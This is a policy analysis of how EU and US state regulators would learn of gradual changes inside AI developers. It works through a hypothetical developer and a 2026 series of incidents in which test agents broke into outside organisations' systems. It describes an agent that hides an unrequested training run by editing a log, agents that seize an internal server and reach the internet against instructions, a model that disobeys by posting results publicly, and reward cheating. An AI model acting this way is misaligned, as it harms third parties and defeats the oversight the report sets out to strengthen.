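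In all three states, developers send urgent warnings, due within 24 hours, to whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police, so the office that collects the ordinary reports may not hear first. The public will learn about incidents much later, through yearly summaries that don't name companies. The summaries begin in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

The states also allow for federal reporting. California can let developers follow a federal rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, even if it doesn't require reports to the state. That could leave California with less information than it has now. New York would still require copies of the federal incident reports. Illinois would accept a federal substitute only if it also required independent audits.

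### One permission under four regimes

Larch's engineers already let their agent read and write the company's code. Suppose that on 5 April 2027 they also let it launch training runs without human approval. The weights stay the same, nobody outside Larch gains access, and nothing goes wrong. Larch has signed the EU Code and is large enough for the state laws to apply.

Larch's reporting duty in the EU depends first on whether it also offers the model on the market. If it does, a model report already exists, and the new permission resembles two of the Code's examples: access to additional tools and a material change in use. If Larch decides that the permission materially undermines its safety explanation, and the new assessment takes six weeks, the AI Office would have the updated report in late May. If Larch decides that the explanation still holds, the office would wait for the next six-monthly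 update. Since the last report was dated 1 March, that update would come on 1 September, 149 days after the change.

Even then, the change might be hard to spot. The updated report has to describe the model's use in developing other models, but only as part of a general account. Larch could write that the model "supports research and training operations", which would be true both before and after April.

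If the model has never been on the market, Larch has no report to update and no six-monthly deadline to meet. The Code still expects developers to assess risks throughout a model's life, and a material change in how Larch develops its models could require a framework review. The AI Office would receive the result only if Larch changed the framework, or perhaps in the report on a later model that the agent had helped to train, so it might never learn of the permission. Kwon and Casper list this kind of ambiguous scope as one of three gaps that let internal systems escape oversight.

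In California, Larch owes no transparency report, because it hasn't deployed anything to a third party. If its framework promised human approval for training runs and Larch removes that promise, it must publish the change within 30 days. The deadline is 5 May if it edits the framework on the day it grants the permission. Otherwise, the Office of Emergency Services can learn of the permission only through a summary of internal-use risk. If Larch assesses the new risk and reports at the end of each quarter, the summary arrives on 30 June, 86 days after the permission is granted. If it reports yearly in December instead, and the state accepts that schedule as reasonable, the wait is 270 days. If Larch doesn't make a new assessment, it has nothing new to include in a summary.

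New York would probably learn of the permission on 30 June too, and its office could refuse to let Larch report only once a year. The office could also propose a rule requiring notice whenever a developer lets a model start training runs, but the Act doesn't require such a rule. Illinois would get its summary on the same quarterly schedule. An Illinois auditor couldn't examine the permission under the new duty until 2028, and would treat it as a deviation only if Larch's framework restricted it.

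Suppose that on 10 May engineers discover that the agent has started a run they never requested and edited a log to hide it. The American laws cover this kind of deception if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If Larch accepts that it does, it should report the event to New York and Illinois by 13 May and to California by 25 May. If Larch instead treats the event as a bug in a logging tool, it may report nothing. In the EU, the event doesn't clearly fit any of the serious-incident categories, since the agent harmed no one and damaged no infrastructure or property. It might count as a near miss, which could require an updated model report but has no deadline in days.

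This result would reverse if an outsider copied the agent's weights on 10 May and Larch noticed the same day. Larch should then report the theft to the AI Office by 15 May, but none of the three states counts it as a critical safety incident unless it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm. A developer could therefore have to report a theft in California to the AI Office but not, under SB 53, to California.

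Whether Larch must report the permission itself depends on what its own framework and model report say. If either names unsupervised training runs as a risk, at least one regulator should hear about the permission within weeks or months. If neither mentions them, the laws give Larch many reasonable grounds for not disclosing the permission until the next scheduled report, and sometimes not even then.

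### Attaching duties to the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers as entities, which would avoid part of this problem. Their example trigger is spending more than $1 billion in a calendar year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. Covered developers would have duties concerning their activities as a whole, including security, governance and internal use of models.

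Critics of thresholds based on training mainly argue that the computing power used in training is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending more computing power on each question, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. The computing power used in training is also hard to measure, because lawmakers would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing power used to generate training data with another model.

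The state laws' internal-use summaries cover only *frontier models*, those above the 10^26 threshold, so they might not cover Larch's permission. Suppose Larch's engineers move the agent to a smaller, cheaper model below that threshold. Larch would still be a large frontier developer because of its flagship model, but its summaries wouldn't have to cover the agent. A duty attached to the company could cover both models, as well as a system of many small models working together.

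Ball and Ramakrishnan also want to catch dangers that no report on a model would show. A company might poorly protect a valuable training method, or quietly abolish an internal body that guards against such failures. Two models that are safe separately might also be dangerous together, for example if one is a capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and the other is a weaker model with that knowledge.

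Under one possible reporting scheme, a developer would regularly disclose whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or deploying, and how it had looked for them. Between these regular reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm. Nobody would need to determine whether the decision had created a "new model".

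That would help with Larch by removing the argument about what counts as a new model, but the regular report might still omit the change. Permission to launch training runs is neither a new capability nor a dangerous tendency. It might be a major decision, but Larch would make that judgement and could divide the change into steps that each looked minor. Ball and Ramakrishnan also suggest that transparency rules could cover the monitoring of high-stakes internal deployments, which would suit gradual change better. If a regular report had to list the permissions of such systems, Larch's change would appear in the next one whether or not anyone thought it important.

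The state laws combine a model threshold with a revenue threshold and impose some duties on the whole company, such as following its own framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a mixed design like this as a possible intermediate step. They expect spending thresholds to need fewer revisions than technical ones because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. To keep its definitions current, California requires its Department of Technology to review them every year from 2027 and recommend changes to the legislature.

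A developer could try to avoid company-based rules by splitting its research among subsidiaries so that none reached the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat connected companies as one, and that attempts to hide would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. Their argument seems sound, and all three state laws already count the revenue of affiliates.

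Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to the objection that company-based rules would miss dangerous models built by smaller firms. If the ability to help someone make a biological weapon spread to models well behind the frontier, a company could build such a model for far less than $1 billion and owe no reports. They suggest strengthening critical infrastructure against attack, and maintain that the largest developers would still need rules of their own because the most advanced systems would pose risks that weaker ones did not. That reply is probably enough if the aim is to notice changes inside companies like Larch, but it would not help an oversight body find a small company that had just given a dangerous model to its first customers.

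## What can oversight bodies find out for themselves?

The AI Office could still learn of Larch's new permission before the next scheduled report. EU law provides for officials to question the company, test the model, or hear from someone who works there. The British and American institutes rely mostly on testing, which they do only with a developer's consent.

Testing is a poor way to find this change because the model behind Larch's agent is the same as before. Tests are more useful when a developer has retrained a model or weakened its safeguards.

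### Asking, testing and ordering changes

The AI Office usually starts by talking to developers. Its staff have held "technical compliance dialogues" with them since 2025, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these as the Commission's first choice even after it gained formal powers. Officials can use the dialogues to ask about things they don't fully understand yet, but a company that answers vaguely probably risks little.

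The next step is a formal request for information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to draw up, and any other information it needs to assess whether the developer is complying. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, list the information required, set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply on a developer's behalf, but the developer remains responsible for their answers.

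Developers have to answer the Commission's requests, although accounts of the penalty for ignoring them differ. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, ignoring a request can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover. The higher amount applies, so the limit is 3% for any company with turnover above €500 million. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission would have to send a second request before it could impose a fine.

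What the AI Office learns from a request depends heavily on the wording. If it asks Larch whether its use of the model has changed materially, Larch can answer "no" in good faith. If it asks which actions agents can take in the training cluster without human approval, Larch has to disclose the permission or risk a fine for a misleading answer. But officials would have to think of that question and connect it to one of Larch's duties under the Act. Article 91 probably doesn't entitle them to a weekly list of everything Larch's agents are allowed to do.

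The Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the model through its programming interface or other means, including its source code. A developer that obstructs an evaluation faces the same maximum fine.

The European Commission was still preparing for such work in September 2026. It was building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and had invited bids for technical help, including with evaluating agents. Even a well-equipped evaluator could miss Larch's permission when testing through the customer interface.

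Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* notes that developers normally have a right to be heard before the Commission takes such a step.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools. But he told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a company could respond by shutting down one model and using another. Also, if the Commission withdrew Larch's model from the EU market, Larch's engineers could presumably keep using it internally at an office outside the EU.

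The Commission also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. It can also ask the Commission to request information it needs, but the Commission decides whether to do so. The experts may recognise a dangerous trend in published research before officials do. They don't routinely see companies' permission settings, so they would probably hear about Larch's change only by chance.

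The office's power to enter a developer's premises is limited. Mondaq describes inspections and interviews only for *AI systems*, the finished products built on models, and only for those under the office's exclusive control. These include systems a company builds on its own model. An investigation of Larch's customer agent might therefore bring officials into the building where the internal agent runs, but they would have to keep to the subject of the investigation.

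### What insiders and customers can report

Officials don't need to think of the right question if someone brings them the answer. The AI Office introduced three channels for this when enforcement began. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the differences between them:

| Channel | Who can use it | Anonymous? | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a developer, such as engineers and contractors | Yes; officials can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox | Model developers, and AI systems that the office oversees |
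| Downstream complaint | Companies that build AI systems on another developer's model | No | Model developers' duties, including risk evaluation, cybersecurity and incident reporting |
| General complaint tool | Individuals and organisations | No | AI systems that the office oversees, but not model developers' duties |

The whistleblower tool seems the most useful for finding gradual internal changes. An engineer at Larch knows on the first day that nobody has to approve training runs any more. If she reports this within a week, the AI Office learns of it about 20 weeks sooner than it would from the September report. However, she has to think the change is worth reporting. Larch widened the agent's permissions in small steps, and an engineer who considered each step reasonable might never report any of them to the AI Office.

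Business customers are better placed to notice other changes, though they would learn nothing about Larch's training cluster. They could find that an updated model refuses fewer dangerous requests or has started to ignore limits set in their own product, and they would have logs to prove it.

### The first EU requests

The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in their dealings with the AI Office, dates the first letters to Monday 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, told Euractiv in an interview published on 26 August that the letters had gone out that week. Mondaq's date of 29 August is therefore too late for the first letters. It may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen wrote the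 following weekend, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quoted.

The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had sent requests about safety and copyright to more than 30 companies. The safety inquiry probably involved fewer companies than that, because according to Euractiv the figure refers to the copyright requests. These went to companies that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright.

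Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received safety requests, but wouldn't name them. She said the Commission hadn't written to every developer because it was already in close contact with some. The number of companies that received safety questions is therefore unknown.

Virkkunen described the safety questions in general terms:

- how developers protect their models, including the buildings and equipment, so that neither people nor AI can steal them
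- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations
- how they monitor the use of a model after its public release.

These are sensible questions for checking whether a company has adequate procedures. They are less useful for detecting change, because there are no earlier answers to compare them with. If the office repeats its questions in February, it can compare the new answers with those from August. Virkkunen's list also doesn't mention internal deployment, although that summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, happened during the companies' own tests.

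The Commission at first refused to say whether those two companies had received requests. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that these were only "simple" requests and that dialogue with all the companies was continuing, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", and the word "simple" could mislead a developer. For AI systems, a company can decline to answer a simple request, according to Mondaq, but Article 91 contains no such exception for models.

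By October the Commission was naming OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews article, reports that the AI Office wrote to them because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It isn't clear whether these letters were part of the August batch. The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that both companies were already talking to the Commission in July. If the Euronews account is right, officials didn't get everything they wanted from those talks and had to demand it formally.

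The Commission says developers have since handed over information, though Regnier declined to give details. In early October, The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* mentioned requests for information as the only enforcement step the Commission had taken so far. That suggests officials had used Article 91 but not their powers to evaluate models and order changes. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called requests a necessary first step that couldn't enforce the Act on their own.

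### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The Commission has no doubt that it does, and told Soares that developers' duties run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Regnier has put it more narrowly, saying the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a developer's loss of control affects the EU's internal market, for example through a cyberattack.

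Four members of the European Parliament disagree, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. They argue that the current rules don't apply to research, testing or development and leave Europeans unprotected. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market.

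Article 2(8) supports the members of Parliament because it excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. But the exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that a test became this kind of testing when the model reached a real company's servers. A developer could reply that the phrase refers to planned trials and that nobody planned for the model to reach those servers.

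The Commission's reading seems to fit the purpose of the law better, since a model can cause serious damage before anyone sells it, but it is harder to reconcile with the wording. A court may eventually have to decide. Until then, a developer has a respectable argument for withholding information about a model it has never released.

The argument is much weaker if the developer already sells a related model in the EU. Because the Code of Practice can count several versions as one model, officials could ask about an unreleased version as part of an inquiry into the marketed one. Pandit similarly suggests that the AI Office could check whether companies that signed the Code are keeping their promises to reassess risks after serious incidents and add safeguards where necessary. According to Soares, the Commission has already treated one test incident as reportable, acknowledging that OpenAI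 had failed to submit a required report after its models escaped a test in May.

This means the AI Office can probably ask Larch about the agent's new permission if the same model is on sale in Europe. If Larch has kept the model to itself and nothing has gone wrong outside the company, even Regnier's version might not give the office a reason to intervene.

### Testing by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation don't depend on these definitions, because developers invite them to test models. In August 2024 the American body, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Testers can run the same tasks on each new model and compare its results with the previous model's before the public gets access. They can also find weaknesses that a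 company hasn't discovered and so can't disclose, such as the universal jailbreaks that the two bodies found.

The drawback of this arrangement is that the developer decides what to offer. Larch might give the British institute its next public model and six weeks to test it, without thinking to mention an internal agent that runs on the old one. The institute would have no right to ask for that agent's permission logs. If it asked anyway and Larch refused, the institute would still learn something from the refusal, because Larch usually cooperates.

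A legal power to evaluate models doesn't guarantee access to them. According to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, negotiated for months before it could test Claude Mythos, because the US government had restricted the model's distribution abroad. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. Article 92 might not solve the problem, because the Commission can fine Anthropic for obstruction but can't overrule an American export order.

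In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, can also compel companies to hand over documents. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Such an inquiry could obtain internal records that the American testers see only by invitation. But the FTC investigates possible violations of the laws it enforces, and an increase in risk isn't necessarily a violation.

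The day before, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor with good access might well notice a change like Larch's, but the accord is voluntary, so the government couldn't use it to force a company to share what the auditor found.

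### Staff and willingness to act

The AI Office employs around 125 people, according to The New Indian Express. Only some of them work on frontier models, because the office also oversees other AI products and supports European AI development. Benifei considers this nowhere near enough, and Pandit also wants far more people and technical expertise. The August requests alone would have produced replies from dozens of companies, mostly about copyright. In 2023, the UK government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. The institute has no rules to enforce, so it can concentrate on research and testing.

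Few governments seem well prepared for this work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found most of them stronger on institutions than on evaluating models or verifying companies' claims. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The method may miss countries that test models in secret, but probably few do.

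The EU may also hesitate to use its powers. The official who spoke about Mythos conceded that the bloc might think twice before fully enforcing the Act against American companies, because Europe depends on their technology. This hesitation probably matters more for an order to withdraw a popular model than for requests for information, which carry little political risk for the Commission. A developer that doubts the Commission would ever order a withdrawal has less reason to volunteer bad news in a dialogue.

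## Who noticed the agent incidents of 2026, and how late did governments learn of them?

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into the systems of outside organisations during the companies' own tests. No oversight body was first to notice any of the four cases described here. Hugging Face caught one attack while it was happening. In the other three, the developer or its testing contractor found the intrusion weeks or months later.

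### Hugging Face, July

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full ability to exploit software flaws. Its technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face's own analysis covers events from 9 July and found an agent in its systems about two and a half days before the main attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. If the attack ended on 13 July, Hugging Face detected it on about 11 July.

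According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and said it had contacted law enforcement, but it didn't yet know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems. A day later OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, compared findings with Hugging Face and realised that both companies were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

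In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that people familiar with the investigation told Reuters OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI's own tool raised the alert, but only on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended.

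The FBI's early knowledge did little for oversight of AI, because regulators can't learn about a frontier developer's risks from a report of a hack by an unknown attacker. It is unknown when OpenAI first told a government that its models were responsible. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) cited OpenAI's public disclosure when they asked the company for a briefing, and complained that it had apparently failed to detect the activity in real time.

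### The Medicare portal, June

In June, OpenAI had an internal agent research public spending on medicine. The agent reached non-public parts of a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. It saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and neither side has found evidence that it reached patient records, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026).

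The 84 days in that title run from the access on 18 June to OpenAI's email to Services Australia on 10 September, but those dates come from different time zones, and the gap is 83 days in either one. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave the same two dates. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the government later tabled in parliament, puts the access at between 4am and 5am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. The email arrived at 2.42am on 10 September, when it was still 9 September in California.

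The public learned of the intrusion on 24 September, 98 days after 18 June. That period breaks down as follows:

- 54 days until OpenAI found the activity on 11 August, the date given in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*
- 30 days until OpenAI emailed Services Australia
- 9 days until the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard
- 5 days until Albanese's announcement.

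OpenAI attributed the 30 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) notes that the company later accepted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of which appeared to cover the Medicare case. The framework puts cases affecting third parties on a slower track, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

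The email to Services Australia was fairly frank. It disclosed that the model had created a small test file on the server, but Novaknown found nothing in the account OpenAI published two weeks later to confirm Albanese's claim that the agent had written files.

The government caused some of the delay. OpenAI had written to a public tip inbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated its impact as low and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. The AI Safety Institute heard four days later, after someone in the minister's office asked whether the agency had involved it. The office wanted this done early the next week because "we will get asked when they were advised". The detection lag for the Institute, the body that specialises in AI, was therefore 93 days, or 92 by Australian dates.

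A legal deadline could have removed only part of this delay. If Australia had had a 72-hour rule like New York's, and the clock had started on 11 August, OpenAI would have had to report the intrusion by 14 August, 57 days after it happened. The first 54 days would have passed anyway, because OpenAI didn't yet know about the intrusion. The rule might not have applied at all, since the intrusion injured nobody.

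### The Anthropic and Gemini incidents

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all such tests that day and had found three incidents by 24 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) dates the earliest to April. The tests used an environment from an outside firm, Irregular. The environment had internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

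Anthropic contacted Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In one of the incidents, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The package registry's automatic security systems removed it after about an hour, but nobody seems to have traced it to Anthropic before Anthropic investigated.

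Google's case involved the same contractor and a similar mistake. In May, a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during one of Irregular's tests. Irregular told Google in late July, and Google said it had informed the companies and federal authorities, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. BOL News' *Google Gemini hacks three companies during security test* reports that Irregular says it also informed the companies in July.

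Google didn't tell the public about the incidents until the Wall Street Journal asked about them. It confirmed them on Friday 18 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google gave two reasons for not disclosing them earlier. The company said that the intrusions had done no harm, and that it didn't regard them as misalignment because the model had stopped once it identified the targets as real.

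Those are arguable reasons for not alarming the public, but they would be poor reasons for not telling an oversight body, which needs to know when a safeguard fails even if the failure does no harm. Google did tell the authorities, though it hasn't said which ones or when.

### The lags compared

The table gives each lag in days from the event. Where a company gave only a month, the range covers every possible date in that month, and "late July" means 21–31 July. Counting the Hugging Face case from 9 July would add two days to each of its lags.

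| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI and Medicare | Anthropic and three organisations | Google and three companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11 July | 18 June | April for the earliest; exact date unknown | May; exact date unknown |
| Developer knew | 20 July: 9 days | 11 August: 54 days | 24 July: 85–114 days | Late July: 51–91 days |
| Affected party knew | About 11 July: 0 days | Email sent 10 September: 84 days; read 11 September: 85 days | 27 July for two: 88–117 days; unknown for the third | July, according to Irregular: 31–91 days |
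| Government told | Of the intrusion, by 16 July: at most 5 days; of OpenAI's role: unknown | Services Australia, 10 September: 84 days; AI Safety Institute, 19 September: 93 days | Unknown | Unknown |
| Public learned | Of the intrusion, 16 July: 5 days; of OpenAI's role, 21 July: 10 days | 24 September: 98 days | 30 July: 91–120 days | 18 September: 110–140 days |
| First to notice | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Anthropic | Irregular |

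The "government told" row matters most for oversight but has the most gaps. Only Australia's government has published a detailed account of when its officials found out.

In the Medicare and Anthropic cases, the developers overlooked the intrusions for far longer than they took to report them. Once they knew, Anthropic took three days to write to the affected organisations and OpenAI took 30 days to write to Services Australia. Google may be different, because it knew by the end of July and said nothing publicly for at least seven weeks.

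### The gradual change behind the incidents

Each of these lags is measured from an intrusion, but the risk had been growing for months before, as developers gave agents in internal testing longer tasks and more access to tools. Anthropic's first cybersecurity evaluation, in February 2025, consisted of 40 challenges. The July 2026 review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. These figures count different things, but testing had clearly grown a great deal.

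OpenAI had seen signs of the change before July. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models had usually given up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that existing evaluations had missed, and they paused access. They then built new tests and a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging one action at a time, before restoring limited access.

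OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to Hugging Face. It had restored access several weeks earlier, so staff had probably known since June at the latest that a more persistent model could behave in ways their tests didn't catch. An oversight body would want this kind of early sign, but none of the four legal regimes requires a report solely because a developer pauses internal access. The public account came nine days after the main attack on Hugging Face began.

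One of the model's failures happened in public. Staff had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but it also submitted them to a public contest for training small language models efficiently. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already used the method. Anyone following the contest could have seen the entry, but only OpenAI knew that the model had disobeyed an instruction.

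OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes several more warning signs. By about 26 May, 46 days before the main attack, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity in a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal server. They shut it down and added protections, and testing resumed on 7 July. The managers responsible for incident response hadn't yet understood the significance of the agents' messages.

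These decisions are easy to judge too harshly in hindsight, because a test that asks models to hack things will produce suspicious activity, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts led nowhere. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Its response to the discovery on 5 July seems the hardest to excuse, because by then the agents had taken over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. These dates come from OpenAI alone. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July.

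OpenAI's later review of its training records provided the most direct evidence of gradual change. The review showed that cheating, in which a model gets the answer to a task by a route its designers didn't intend, had become more common over the training runs behind the models in the incident. Most of the cheating was mundane, such as finding an answer on a public website. OpenAI might have noticed the rise earlier if someone had been tracking it.

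The company also had safeguards that might have caught the attack. It had left the new protections for long-running models out of the cybersecurity test to measure what the models could do without them. It later ran another of its review systems on records from the incident and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. A monitor that alerted staff without stopping the model would probably not have spoiled the measurement.

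The Anthropic and Google incidents fit this account less well. Neither company had gradually decided to give its agents internet access, and Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than a problem with the model's values. Still, growing capability made an ordinary mistake more dangerous, because a model from a few years earlier would probably have done much less damage with the same open connection.

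None of the four cases shows how fast that danger grew. Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. At the same rate, twice as many runs would include about twelve affected ones. A rise in incidents could therefore mean that agents had become more dangerous or only that developers were running more of them. An oversight body would need to know the number of runs to tell which.

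### Incidents that nobody noticed

The table includes only incidents that somebody found. The agents in these four cases entered the systems of eight main victims, and only Hugging Face is on record as noticing by itself. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's case had noticed nothing, and Services Australia apparently learned of its incident from OpenAI's email. It is unclear whether the other four had noticed anything. If most victims don't notice, a developer that doesn't search its logs will rarely hear about its own incidents.

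The four discoveries were also linked. Hugging Face's investigation helped OpenAI recognise what its agents had done, and OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its logs. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in a review prompted by the Hugging Face incident. Irregular told Google about Gemini in late July, around the time Anthropic was asking Irregular about its own incidents, so that discovery probably has the same origin. If Hugging Face had missed the attack in July, the other three cases might still be unknown.

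This makes it hard to infer a trend from the number of disclosures. Suppose that 20 intrusions happen in each of two years, and that companies find 20% of them in the first year and 40% in the second because they search harder. The count rises from four to eight even though the agents are no more dangerous. Comparisons between companies have the same problem, since a company that never searches will disclose the fewest intrusions.

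*What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, an analysis by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, cautioned that two companies' disclosures in nine days didn't establish an industry pattern. Meta and Google have since acknowledged incidents, which makes a wider problem more likely. But the Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents all involved Irregular's tests, so they partly reflect one contractor's mistakes.

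The companies' findings also depend on which records they search. Anthropic's review covered cybersecurity tests. A search limited to those tests would have missed the agent that entered the Medicare portal, because that agent was looking up health spending. OpenAI's review was much broader, covering billions of evaluation and training runs, according to Information Age. It could still have missed intrusions that its search methods couldn't detect.

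The recorded lags are probably also too short, because they include only incidents that someone has already found. If a company discovers another June 2026 intrusion in summer 2027, its lag will be about a year.

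## Why can a supervisor miss a gradual shift?

Most of the 2026 incidents became public late because developers took weeks or months to find them. But an oversight body could miss a gradual change even if every developer knew its own systems well and reported on time. Researchers have documented some of the reasons in AI by reading the laws and testing the models. Others, such as people growing used to small risks, come mostly from other industries.

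### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper studied the EU, California and New York rules as they stood in January 2026, along with a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps that could let a company's internal systems escape oversight: rules with unclear scope, compliance checks made at one point in time, and regulators' dependence on companies for information.

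California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments when deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". If five engineers at Larch use an agent in January, 50 in March and 500 in June, it is unclear under either law when the review is due. The federal bill would require developers to hand over materials on request, but its ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only when a model leaves the company.

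Kwon and Casper illustrate the problem with checks at a single point in time by imagining a company that assesses an internal system in January. Throughout February, staff fine-tune it daily, connect it to new tools and change how they work with it. By March its capabilities may be substantially different, but the company does not have to disclose this if its own criteria treat each change as immaterial. A quarterly summary eventually arrives, but it does not include the underlying test data.

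A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls under its powers and then demands documents about it. When a company uses a system only internally, the company holds the facts needed for the first step, such as how much computing power went into training and what staff use the model for. The regulator may therefore need information from the company before it can demand any. New York's register of developers identifies the companies to watch, but not the systems they run internally. Incident reports describe failures, so they don't show what normal operation looked like beforehand.

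Insiders could supply some of this information, but SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if their work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary engineer at Larch who noticed the agent's growing permissions might not qualify. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law.

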